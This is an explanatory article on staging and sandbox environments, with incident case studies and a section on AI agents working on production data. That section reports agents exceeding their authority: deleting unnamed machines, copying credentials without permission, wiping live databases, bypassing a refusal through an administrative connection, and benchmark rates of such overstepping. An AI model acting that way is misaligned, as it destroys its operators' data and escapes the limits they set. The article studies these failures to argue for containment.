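# Staging and sandbox environments for AI systems that work on production data

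## What are staging and sandbox environments, and why do software teams use them?

A staging environment is a separate copy of a live software system, as close to the original as practical, where a team tries a change before releasing it. A sandbox is an isolated place where code can run without affecting anything outside it. Both are separate from the production environment, which is the live system that users depend on, and from production data, which is the real records in that system, such as those of customers, orders and payments. Teams use them because working systems mostly break when somebody changes them. Roughly 70% of outages come from changes in a live system, according to Google's *Introduction* to its handbook on running large services, though the figure is some years old and reflects Google's own experience.

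### One change, from laptop to live system

Suppose an online shop that has only sold in dollars wants to start selling in euros. Each order in its database now needs to record a currency, so a developer writes a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) that adds a currency column to the orders table. The developer also writes code that fills in the column at checkout and reads it when printing a receipt.

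The developer first runs both on a laptop, against a small database. A script builds the database's structure from scratch, then adds a few dozen invented orders. This catches crude faults, such as a misspelt column name or a dollar sign on a euro receipt. It may miss subtler ones, partly because many developers run lighter software on the laptop than in production. A common pairing is SQLite on the laptop and PostgreSQL, a heavier database, in production. According to *Dev/prod parity*, one of the Twelve-Factor App's rules for building web applications, small incompatibilities between the two can cause code that passed its tests to fail in production.

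The developer then submits the work to version control, the team's shared record of its code, which starts an automatic process. Humble and Farley (2010), in *Continuous Delivery*, call the whole route from this point to release a deployment pipeline. In its first stage, a server compiles the code and runs short tests on small pieces of it, ideally in under five minutes. If the new currency code clashes with something a colleague wrote yesterday, or a function returns the wrong total, the team soon finds out. But these tests check pieces of the code separately, so they can miss problems in the application as a whole. Humble and Farley recall a project with about 80 developers whose tests covered around 90% of the code. A tiny bug stopped the application from starting properly, and nobody noticed for three weeks because the developers ran the tests but hardly ever ran the application.

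So the next stage installs the complete shop in a test environment and tests it the way a customer would use it. An automated test places an order in euros, refunds it and checks the invoice. At this stage, the team might discover that the monthly sales report adds euros to dollars without converting them. People then try the shop by hand to find problems that the scripts don't check for, such as a currency menu that shoppers misread.

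Staging is the last environment before release. Humble and Farley define it as a testing environment identical to production, with the same network layout and firewall settings, the same operating system and patches, the same supporting software, and data in a known, valid state. For the shop, staging may be the first place where the migration runs on years of accumulated orders. Suppose the developer made the currency field compulsory and gave it no default value. PostgreSQL will add such a column to an empty table, like the one on the developer's laptop, but the command fails on a table that already holds orders. Or the migration might work, but take so long to fill in the field on ten million old orders that nobody can check out in the meantime. Staging would also be the first environment to reveal a firewall rule that blocks the new euro payment provider.

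The team also rehearses the release. Humble and Farley insist on using the same installation script in every environment, so that it has run many times by release day, and they want the team to practise reversing the release too. The team then runs that script in production, perhaps for a small share of customers first (a canary release). Returning to the old code is fairly easy if that version is still ready to run. Data is harder to deal with, and Humble and Farley consider migrating production data to be usually the most complex problem in both releasing and reversing a release. For example, if the shop goes back to its old code after a day of euro sales, that code will treat those orders as if they were in dollars.

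### Finding faults and containing damage

In this story, staging helped the team find faults before customers did. A separate environment can also contain the damage when somebody makes a mistake. If the migration had wiped the orders table in staging, the team would have lost an afternoon, but customers would not have been affected.

Finding faults requires an environment that resembles production, while containing damage requires one that is isolated from it. A system can have either property without the other. If the shop's staging copy matches production in every detail, it includes the credential for the payment provider, and a test purchase will charge a real card. (A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do.) On a machine with no network connection and only three invented orders, a developer can delete anything without consequence,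 but a migration that succeeds there is weak evidence that it will succeed on ten million orders.

A sandbox contains a program by limiting what it can do. The definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, all describe a restricted environment, where an untrusted program gets only essential permissions and usually cannot access the file system or the network. Teams now also use sandboxes for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can run commands, call services and change data in many steps without a person doing each one.

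Isolation also gives teams more freedom to experiment. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, keep their servers and data in accounts. AWS describes a typical sandbox account as having no connection to the customer's other services and no access to its internal data, and this type of account allows the most freedom. A development account has limited access to the customer's services and to development data, so it suits day-to-day work better but allows less freedom.

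A staging environment should match production but be isolated from it. It can do both because its design and behaviour can be the same as production's while its network and credentials are separate. AWS's *Review Test and Production Environments Solution* recommends building test and production as separate networks with the same design. In *Config*, Richard Schneeman, a contributor to the web framework Rails who writes as schneems (2017), similarly argues that a staging application should behave exactly like the live one but have different credentials.

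### What has to be separate

Containment is only as good as the weakest of several separations. For the online shop they look like this:

| What | What separation means | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staging has its own database | A deletion in staging removes real orders |
| Credentials | No password or key in staging works on the live system | Staging code can log in to the live database or charge real cards |
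| Network access | No route leads from staging to the live database | A live password that somebody copied by mistake works from staging |
| Configuration | Staging has its own settings, including the addresses of its services | One wrong address sends test commands to the live database |
| Backups | No staging credential can alter or delete the backups of live data | One mistake destroys both the data and the means of restoring it |

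Credentials matter most in practice. According to schneems, an application that holds only a development key for the payment service cannot charge a card, whatever mode it runs in and whatever its operator types. Even careful people need this protection, because everyone is a bad programmer when tired or hungry. If someone logged in to the staging server can take down the production database, the fault lies in how the environments are set up.

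Separate networks add protection, but they don't replace separate permissions. In *Decide on AWS Account Flavors and Organizational Units*, the consultancy Cloud Posse points out that two private networks inside one AWS account separate traffic but not permissions, and that there is no practical way to divide those permissions between staging and production. Somebody with broad rights in that account can delete a live database through the cloud provider's own controls, without connecting to it over the shop's network. This is why teams are advised to use a separate account for each environment. Accounts have no access to each other until someone explicitly allows it (AWS, 2025). AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating them as high. AWS charges by use, not by the number of accounts, so it isn't recommending this simply to sell more accounts.

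### How test code reaches a live database

A program normally connects to its database over a network, using the address and password in its settings. A program running on a test machine can therefore access real orders if its settings contain those for the production database.

The Twelve-Factor App's *Config* requires teams to keep everything that varies between installations, including database addresses and credentials, strictly out of the code. Humble and Farley also keep these differences separate, because a team that wants to release exactly the program it tested must install the same files in every environment. A team can then swap one database for another without changing any code, as Heroku's *Development and Configuration Principles* explains for customers of its web hosting service. Heroku's *Configuration and Config Vars* describes a common case, in which staging and production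 run the same code but keep their files in different storage. The drawback is that a single line of settings, rather than the "staging" label on the server, determines whose orders the shop's migration will alter.

Wrong settings can get into test environments through ordinary development work. By default, Rails uses one setting, with values such as "development", "test" and "production", to control both an application's behaviour and its credentials. A team that wants staging to behave like production may therefore load the production settings file in staging. If that file also holds the live credentials, Schneeman notes, staging connects to live services. Sometimes developers make the connection deliberately. In a developers' discussion, *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, Schneeman remarks that people do copy production settings to a laptop for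 an hour when they cannot reproduce a fault without real data.

A default setting can be enough to put a database at risk. In January 2010, Alexey Palazhchenko filed a request titled *Make it harder to ruin your database* with Redmine, a project-management program built on Rails. Redmine's test setup switched the program to test mode only if no other mode was already set. Rails programs routinely empty their database between test runs, so running the tests on a machine set to another mode could purge the wrong data. Palazhchenko added that it was a good thing he had backups. A maintainer made the test setting compulsory that July.

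Rails later added a guard against this kind of accident. Version 5 stores a label in the database recording which environment the database belongs to, and checks that label before running any command that would destroy data. BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production db* gives an example in which a developer's settings point at the production database by mistake. When the developer runs a command that would reload the database structure and wipe the contents, Rails stops with an error. Another programmer suggested comparing the settings instead, to avoid adding a table for the label. Schneeman replied that this would miss a developer who had pasted the production settings into the development section. The label works in that case because it is stored in the database, where a mistake in the settings cannot change it.

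Anyone can turn the guard off with one setting, and it covers only commands that Rails can identify as destructive. A framework can't distinguish a test email or card payment from a real one, so schneems, who built the guard, still wants live credentials kept out of staging altogether.

### Where the practice came from

The older sequence has four steps: development, testing, acceptance and production. Developers write the program on one system, testers check it on a second, and the customer approves it on a third before it goes live. Moving software through these steps by hand was slow. In Continuous Delivery's *Patterns*, Jez Humble recalls a project at the consultancy ThoughtWorks on which it took weeks to get a new version into a realistic test environment, and the first release to production took a whole weekend. By scripting every step, the team cut installation to less than an hour,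 which was unusual for a large business system in 2005.

Humble (2010), writing on the website Continuous Delivery, credits David Farley and Mark Rickmeier with the idea of the deployment pipeline, which he dates to 2004. Farley (2007), in *The Deployment Pipeline*, presented it as an extension of continuous integration, the habit of building and testing software each time someone submits code. A 2010 book, which Humble announced in the same post, set out the full sequence from first test to release.

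Heroku wrote the Twelve-Factor App in 2011, according to Katz (2024) in *Twelve-Factor App Methodology is now Open Source*. Its tenth rule is to keep development, staging and production as similar as possible. Under this rule, the developers who write a change should also release it, within hours rather than weeks, and every environment should run the same type and version of database. Settings are the exception, because each installation still has its own database address and credentials.

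## What did failures before AI agents show about testing away from live systems?

Detailed public accounts exist of four large failures between 2012 and 2024, at the trading firm Knight Capital, the code-hosting company GitLab, the British bank TSB and the security company CrowdStrike. None involved an AI agent. A missing test environment clearly contributed only at TSB. CrowdStrike had a suitable environment but did not run the crucial test in it. The mistakes at Knight and GitLab happened on live servers, at a point that staging does not cover.

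### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

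Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The firm had written new SMARS code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme opening that day. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If switched on again, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer had all the shares they wanted.

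Knight installed the new code over several days, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

This release would probably have passed tests in staging. The new code worked on the seven servers that had it, so it would also have worked on a correctly installed staging copy. The fault was that one live server differed from the others, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have caught it. Installing in stages didn't help either, presumably because no order carried the reused flag until the exchange's programme opened. Knight did get a warning that morning, when its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. But nobody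 had set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

A separate environment might still have reduced the loss. While the unwanted orders were going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg then started on those servers too, which made the problem worse. If the team had rehearsed that reversal in staging, with orders carrying the reused flag, it would probably have discovered the danger.

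Knight also had an earlier accident that proper separation of test data from live trading would have prevented. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with narrow fixes to that system.

### GitLab: the wrong database server

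On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab deleted about 300 GB of live data by mistake. GitLab described the incident frankly in its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The company kept its live database on a primary server and a standby copy on a secondary. A surge in load had stopped the copying between them, and engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything again to restart it.

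The copying tool then appeared to hang. It was silently waiting for the primary to start sending data, which was normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's documentation made this clear. An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files on the secondary and decided to empty it again, but ran the command on the primary. The engineer noticed the mistake and stopped the command within a second or two, but the data was already gone.

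Keeping staging apart from production could not have prevented this, because both servers were in production and the engineer needed access to them to make the repair. Practising the repair in staging might have helped, since the team could have learned that the silent wait was harmless. GitLab focused on recovering faster and making it more obvious which machine an engineer is using.

Recovery was slow because none of the usual methods worked. GitLab had no daily backups because its backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. The program emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them. GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. The engineers had also already wiped the secondary database.

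GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy of its live database made for staging. It normally made this copy once a day, but an engineer had happened to make an extra one for a test about six hours before the accident. Without that extra copy, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. It still permanently lost about six hours' worth, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

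Staging made a poor backup, though. GitLab had put it on cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. The process that copied data into staging also removed customers' webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, so that staging would not send them by accident. Engineers therefore had to recover the webhooks separately. Regularly restoring the daily backup in a separate environment would have been more dependable. The first attempt would have revealed that there was nothing to restore, but nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups.

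### TSB: two data centres, one tested

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved to a new platform supplied by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The customer data arrived intact, but many customers could not reach their accounts. Up to 1.9 million people were unable to bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England. Tech Monitor puts the total cost to the bank at £366 million.

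The new platform ran in two data centres that served customers at the same time. After a customer logged in at one centre, every later request in that session had to go to the same centre, because the other had no record of the login. Faulty configuration sometimes sent requests to the wrong centre. Customers then saw messages that their session had expired, and many could not log in or make payments.

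The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that fined TSB, explains how testing missed this. TSB's contract with SABIS had envisaged a pre-production (staging) environment. In August 2017 TSB's internal auditors warned that there wasn't one, and the bank committed to getting one before the move. By January 2018 it was clear that it would not be ready in time. TSB had a simplified test copy of the platform, but needed it to rehearse the data transfer.

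TSB therefore ran most of its performance tests on the new live platform, which already served its cash machines, mortgages and public website. Testing both data centres together would have shut down the cash machines for three to four hours. TSB's testing forum first decided to test both anyway, but the bank later agreed informally to SABIS's proposal to test only one. TSB's staff assumed the two centres were identical and reasoned that if one could carry the load, two certainly could. This was a fair argument about capacity, but testing one centre could not expose the fault, which was in how the two worked together.

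Accounts vary on how much the missing test mattered. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board commissioned to investigate, wrote that testing only one data centre made it "impossible" to identify the configuration problems before launch, as quoted by Tech Monitor. The Prudential Regulation Authority more cautiously called the omission a lost opportunity to potentially identify some of them. The BBC reported that TSB accepted that testing both centres might have revealed the problems.

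Engineers could have run that test on a staging platform without disturbing the cash machines, but it would have been useful only if the platform had two data centres and the same configuration mistakes. TSB (2019) stated that the centres differed in places even though their specifications were identical. If engineers had configured a staging copy separately and got it right, the test would have passed while production was still wrong. Testing on the live platform avoids this problem, an advantage the regulator acknowledged. The easiest remedy may have been to accept a few hours without cash machines.

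Another environment also would not have fixed the faults that TSB already knew about. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 4,424 defects still open at launch. TSB considered only 98 of them relevant to the migration, and the firm objected that TSB's count left out major categories. TSB's board disagreed with parts of the firm's report and said the evidence it saw before the launch, including a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, had indicated that the platform was ready.

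TSB's launch plan made any remaining fault more serious. The bank moved most of its operations in one weekend, and the Prudential Regulation Authority described the move as irreversible. TSB brought in IBM after the failure, and IBM's report, quoted by Computer Weekly, described a similar bank migration IBM had worked on. The team on that project ran several trial migrations and reversed them, then opened the new platform to staff, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. IBM was describing its own work, but the approach would have limited how many customers a fault affected before somebody noticed it.

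### CrowdStrike: an update that nobody ran first

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the technical explanation. CrowdStrike extensively tests new versions of its program. Between versions, it sends out small files that tell the existing program what to look for, and it regards these files as configuration data, not code.

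In February 2024, a new version of CrowdStrike's software added a type of detection with 21 fields in its definition, but its code supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because every test file had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never needed to read the missing value. The first few files the company sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.

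The file of 19 July required a specific match in field 21. An automatic checker approved it because the checker treated 21 values as available, based on the definition. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had a separate test environment with a variety of operating systems and workloads, and the new detection type had passed a stress test there. But that test used a sample file, and CrowdStrike did not require a test of every new file until after the outage. Loading the July file on a single test machine with the affected software would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the crash came the next time Windows reported the kind of event that the file was meant to inspect. It did not require heavy traffic or unusual customer data.

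CrowdStrike also sent the file out without a staged rollout. It now starts with a canary release and moves to larger groups of machines only after checking the results. With a staged rollout, the file would still have crashed some customers' computers, but far fewer. A staged rollout also limits the damage from faults that nobody thought to test for, which a staging environment alone cannot do.

### Do faults cost more to fix in production?

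People often justify early testing with poorly sourced figures on repair costs. In one popular version, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online analysis of this claim, traces the figures to 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" and finds little evidence that the institute existed. Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter Computer Things, says the study that everyone cites does not exist.

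The claim that software issues take longer to resolve in later phases could be true despite a bad citation, so it should be checked against better data. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues resolved in later phases did not take consistently or substantially longer than those resolved soon after they were introduced. The researchers suggest that the effect may have been real in the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards, and that modern tools have made late changes much easier.

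The study counts the effect only if the effort in a later phase exceeds the total for all earlier phases. If a fix takes one hour in design and two in coding, it must take more than three in testing to count, so the study could miss a moderate rise. All 171 projects also used the Team Software Process, a development method created by the employer of two of the authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that this method mainly records what teams do rather than changing it much, but teams that keep such careful records may not be typical.

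Other studies do find an increase. Berry lists estimates of how the cost of correcting a mistake in a system's requirements depends on when it is found. In a 2016 study by Langenfeld, the cost was 6.7 times higher in testing than at the requirements stage, and a 2017 study by Hamill has an average ratio of 24. But Menzies and colleagues cite NASA data in which certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* dismisses claims of orders-of-magnitude increases as hand waving, and adds that finding a mistake early also costs money, sometimes more than finding it later. The ratio seems to vary widely with the project and the kind of mistake, and there is no good basis for a general figure of 100.

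These studies measure the work of fixing a fault, not the harm it does before then, so the case for staging doesn't depend on their results. Knight could have fixed its fault by copying some code to one more server, but it could not take back 4 million trades. CrowdStrike had to correct a count from 20 to 21 and add a check, while its customers dealt with millions of crashed computers. At GitLab, programming could not recreate the comments that people had written that evening.

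This suggests testing most carefully where a mistake would be hard to undo. If a team can reverse a change in a minute and a fault would only make a page look wrong, releasing the change to a few users first may be cheaper than maintaining a full copy of production. A command that deletes customer records or sends payments needs to be tested outside production first, and for deletions the team also needs a backup that it has tried to restore.

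## Why does an autonomous AI tool need the separation more than a person does?

An AI agent can delete the wrong database for the same reasons a tired engineer can, and a separate environment protects against both. The agent adds risk because it takes many steps without anyone checking them, often with all of its operator's permissions. Testing an agent is also less reassuring than testing an ordinary program, because the agent may act differently each time it gets the same request. A team would need hundreds of thousands of clean runs to show that destructive acts are very rare.

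### How an ordinary task goes wrong

An agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can differ from what the user meant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes a user who authorised an agent to delete three remote machines by name. The agent couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

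An agent also works faster than anyone can intervene, and may finish three more steps while its operator is still reading one. In 2026, the company PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, according to an account cited in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Most agents inherit their operator's permissions because they run on the operator's computer and can open the same files and use the same saved logins. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user had asked GPT-5.6 to keep a job running on a remote machine, but the job could not read its cloud files. The agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job, although nobody had authorised it to move credentials. *SNARE* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions, gave four agents a routine data migration, and all four exposed production credentials.

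An agent may not know which environment it is in, since a test database and a live one can look alike and accept the same commands. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported accidents offline with invented data and ran five recent models on them. In one, based on an incident at the software company Replit, the agent has to repair a search function. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, so running them to check the repair wipes a live table. The project's README mentions the shared database, but the models still wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live records survived all 15 sessions. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, did better in a small trial and lost nothing in six sessions.

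An agent often treats an error or a refusal as an obstacle to get around. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user wanted fake users added to a staging workspace. When the normal route refused the request, the agent tried to write the fake users directly into the underlying database through an administrative connection. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) points out that some database tools even display a warning that names the option for overriding it.

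### Why a written rule is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction such as "change nothing without asking" is the easiest safeguard to add, but it only makes some actions less likely. It can't block them, because it is text that the model processes along with the rest of the task. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the database rejects any delete command, regardless of what the model was told or how it interpreted the instruction.

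An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session, because agents often shorten the earlier conversation to make room for new material. Wang and colleagues mention an assistant that lost an instruction this way. Its user had told it only to suggest deletions, but it then deleted more than 200 emails.

Written rules help. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. On two of the three models tested, the statement reduced the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from between 15.8% and 21.1% to 3.9%. On the third, the rate fell from 17.1% to zero. In simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly excluded it. That would be good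 enough for many purposes, but two attacks on outsiders in 500 runs would be serious on a live system.

Rules prevented much less harm in harder cases. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's message, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. These sessions were not typical, because they used only the scenarios in which each model had most often caused harm. A more specific warning, placed after every tool output and naming both the hazard and its consequence, worked better. It cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the worst of the other models still caused harm in 62%. Writing such a warning also requires knowing about the hazard beforehand.

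The same researchers also tested defences taken from the original incident reports. Across the five models, 26 of 198 sessions (13%) caused harm when the defence was an instruction, a label or a second model watching the agent. With limits in the tools themselves, such as narrower credentials or lists of permitted actions, 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%) caused harm. When a simulated user had to approve important actions, none of the 135 sessions did. The three groups covered different scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

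Some of the tool limits were also easy to get past. When the researchers rewrote the tasks so that the same harmful action took a different form, harm returned in 98 of 352 sessions. A filter that blocks one wording of a command may miss another. Removing the permission is more reliable, because rewording a command doesn't give the account any new rights.

Withholding a permission only works if the agent can't get it another way. A read-only account offers little protection if an administrator's password is stored in a file on the same computer. Permissions also can't prevent mistakes in actions the task requires. An agent assigned to delete duplicate orders needs permission to delete orders and could delete the wrong ones, so this kind of task needs a trial on a copy of the data first.

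### How often agents overstep on ordinary tasks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Each task ran in a sandbox, and the researchers judged the agent mainly by the commands it ran and the state in which it left the project. They excluded runs in which a model made no progress, so that an incapable model would not look safe. In the remaining runs, the share with harmful actions ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

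Those totals include 289 tasks in which the researchers had hidden malicious instructions in the project. Another 186 tasks had no attacker and are closer to everyday work. The user makes a reasonable request that the agent can carry out safely, but the agent could also take a riskier shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. The models took harmful actions in 68.3% of these runs, and even Opus 4.6 did so in 60.2%. In the remaining 241 tasks, something in the project, such as a README file or a code comment, indicated that doing exactly what the user asked would be unsafe, and the models took harmful actions in 82.5% of runs.

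These figures suggest that once an agent meets a hazard, its own judgement is poor protection. They do not measure how often agents cause harm at work, because every task contains a hazard and a run counts as harmful even if the agent only recommends an unsafe action.

Qu and colleagues measured how often agents do more than the user wanted. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios built around harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds temporary files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. The agent should delete only the temporary files, and it oversteps if it also deletes the settings file. In about 7,500 runs with four agent products, the rate of overstepping averaged 10.8% and ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%.

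The product mattered more than the model inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. The researchers had turned off the permission checks, so the higher figure probably overstates the risk of using Claude Code with its checks on. A person reviewed 50 of the automatic verdicts and found no missed cases of overstepping, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. *SNARE*, a follow-up that generates scenarios to provoke this behaviour, found it in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs.

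Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence about causes, because they paired almost every rebuilt accident with a version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In the Replit scenario, giving the tests their own database removed nearly all the danger, with the same models and the same task.

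### How many clean runs would be enough?

An ordinary program given the same input in the same conditions does the same thing, so a test that passes today should pass tomorrow. A language model's output involves chance, so an agent can pass a test and then fail it although nobody has changed anything, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Several answers may also be acceptable, which makes it harder to define a pass, and there is no agreed measure of how much testing is enough. Qu and colleagues ran the same 76 scenarios twice with one model and different random seeds. The agent overstepped in 6.6% of runs the first time and 21.1% the second.

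A team therefore has to estimate a rate. Suppose each run has a probability p of ending in a destructive act, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record that long would occur less than 5% of the time.

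| Clean runs in a row | Highest rate they leave plausible | Destructive acts at that rate, with 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 500 days |

After 300 clean runs, a tool that runs 200 times a day could still commit two destructive acts a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, or more than four years of testing at that pace. If one run fails along the way, the total rises to about 474,000. The team also has to restart the count when it changes the model or the software around it, since Qu and colleagues found such different rates for one model in two products.

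The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. Wang and colleagues found that differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. When they repeated 15 of their scenarios 30 times each with one model, every scenario that had caused harm before did so again, and the rest stayed clean. A thirtieth clean run of a safe scenario is therefore almost no evidence about how the next scenario will turn out.

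A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how alike those repeats are, from 0 to 1. If 300 clean runs consist of 10 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the scenario fully determines the outcome, then ρ is 1 and the runs count as only 10 independent ones, so the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 19, and the upper bound is still around 15%. Fifty varied scenarios run once each would be better evidence than the 300 runs in either case.

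Testing can't replace containment. A team can easily find an agent's common mistakes in a sandbox, but it can rarely test enough to rule out the uncommon ones. If the agent can't reach the live data, those mistakes can't damage it, so the team doesn't need to know exactly how often they happen.

### People make mistakes too, and models are improving

Madden, writing for the database-tool company Prisma, argues that these accidents are failures of tools more than of agents. Database tools have long relied on users to know which commands are dangerous. People lost data that way before agents did, and agents make the same mistakes faster. Prisma sells a tool designed to prevent those mistakes, but the argument is fair, since the GitLab engineer who emptied the wrong server had no AI help. The benchmarks above also had no human participants, so they cannot show whether a skilled engineer would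 do better.

Abdelwahab, who writes for the hosting company Railway, argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and may make things worse. That overstates the difference, since Knight's staff spread their fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it. A firmer difference is that copies of an agent share the same weaknesses. One engineer may catch what another misses, but a firm that runs the same agent 200 times a day can repeat one misjudgement wherever the same hazard appears.

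Newer models do make fewer mistakes on most measures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production. They fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues found that the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of their scenarios, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. OpenAI's own tests mostly point the same way:

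| OpenAI's test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in simulated office work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.9% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
| Working around an access barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 | GPT-6 Astra: 34 |
| Score for not overwriting users' data (higher is better) | GPT-5.5: 0.88 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.83 |

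The last row shows that a new release can also be worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and suspected that greater persistence was part of the reason. Anthropic rated its later model Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour, and said Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. OpenAI warns that a test with no failures, such as the 0.0% in the first row, does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

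The 54,218 coding tasks are probably the best guide to everyday rates, because OpenAI took them from its employees' past work. GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags are about one in 1,600 tasks, or one every eight days for a firm that gives its agents 200 tasks a day. An automatic monitor raised these flags on simulated work. They cover acts such as uploading code to an unapproved service as well as deletions, so the number of destructive acts would be lower. But firms are likely to give better agents more work. If the rate per task halves while the number of tasks triples, the firm has 50% more accidents, and the damage from each depends on what the agent could reach.

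## What happened when AI agents worked directly on live systems?

An AI agent deleted a live database at SaaStr, a community for software businesses, in July 2025. Another did the same in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and AI. Both organisations recovered their data, and there are first-hand accounts of both accidents. An outage at Amazon in December 2025 also involved an agent, but Amazon and the newspaper that reported it disagree about the cause. Two reports from autumn 2026, about a Swedish television season and a developer's 48,000 files, are much weaker evidence.

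### Replit and SaaStr: one database for testing and live use

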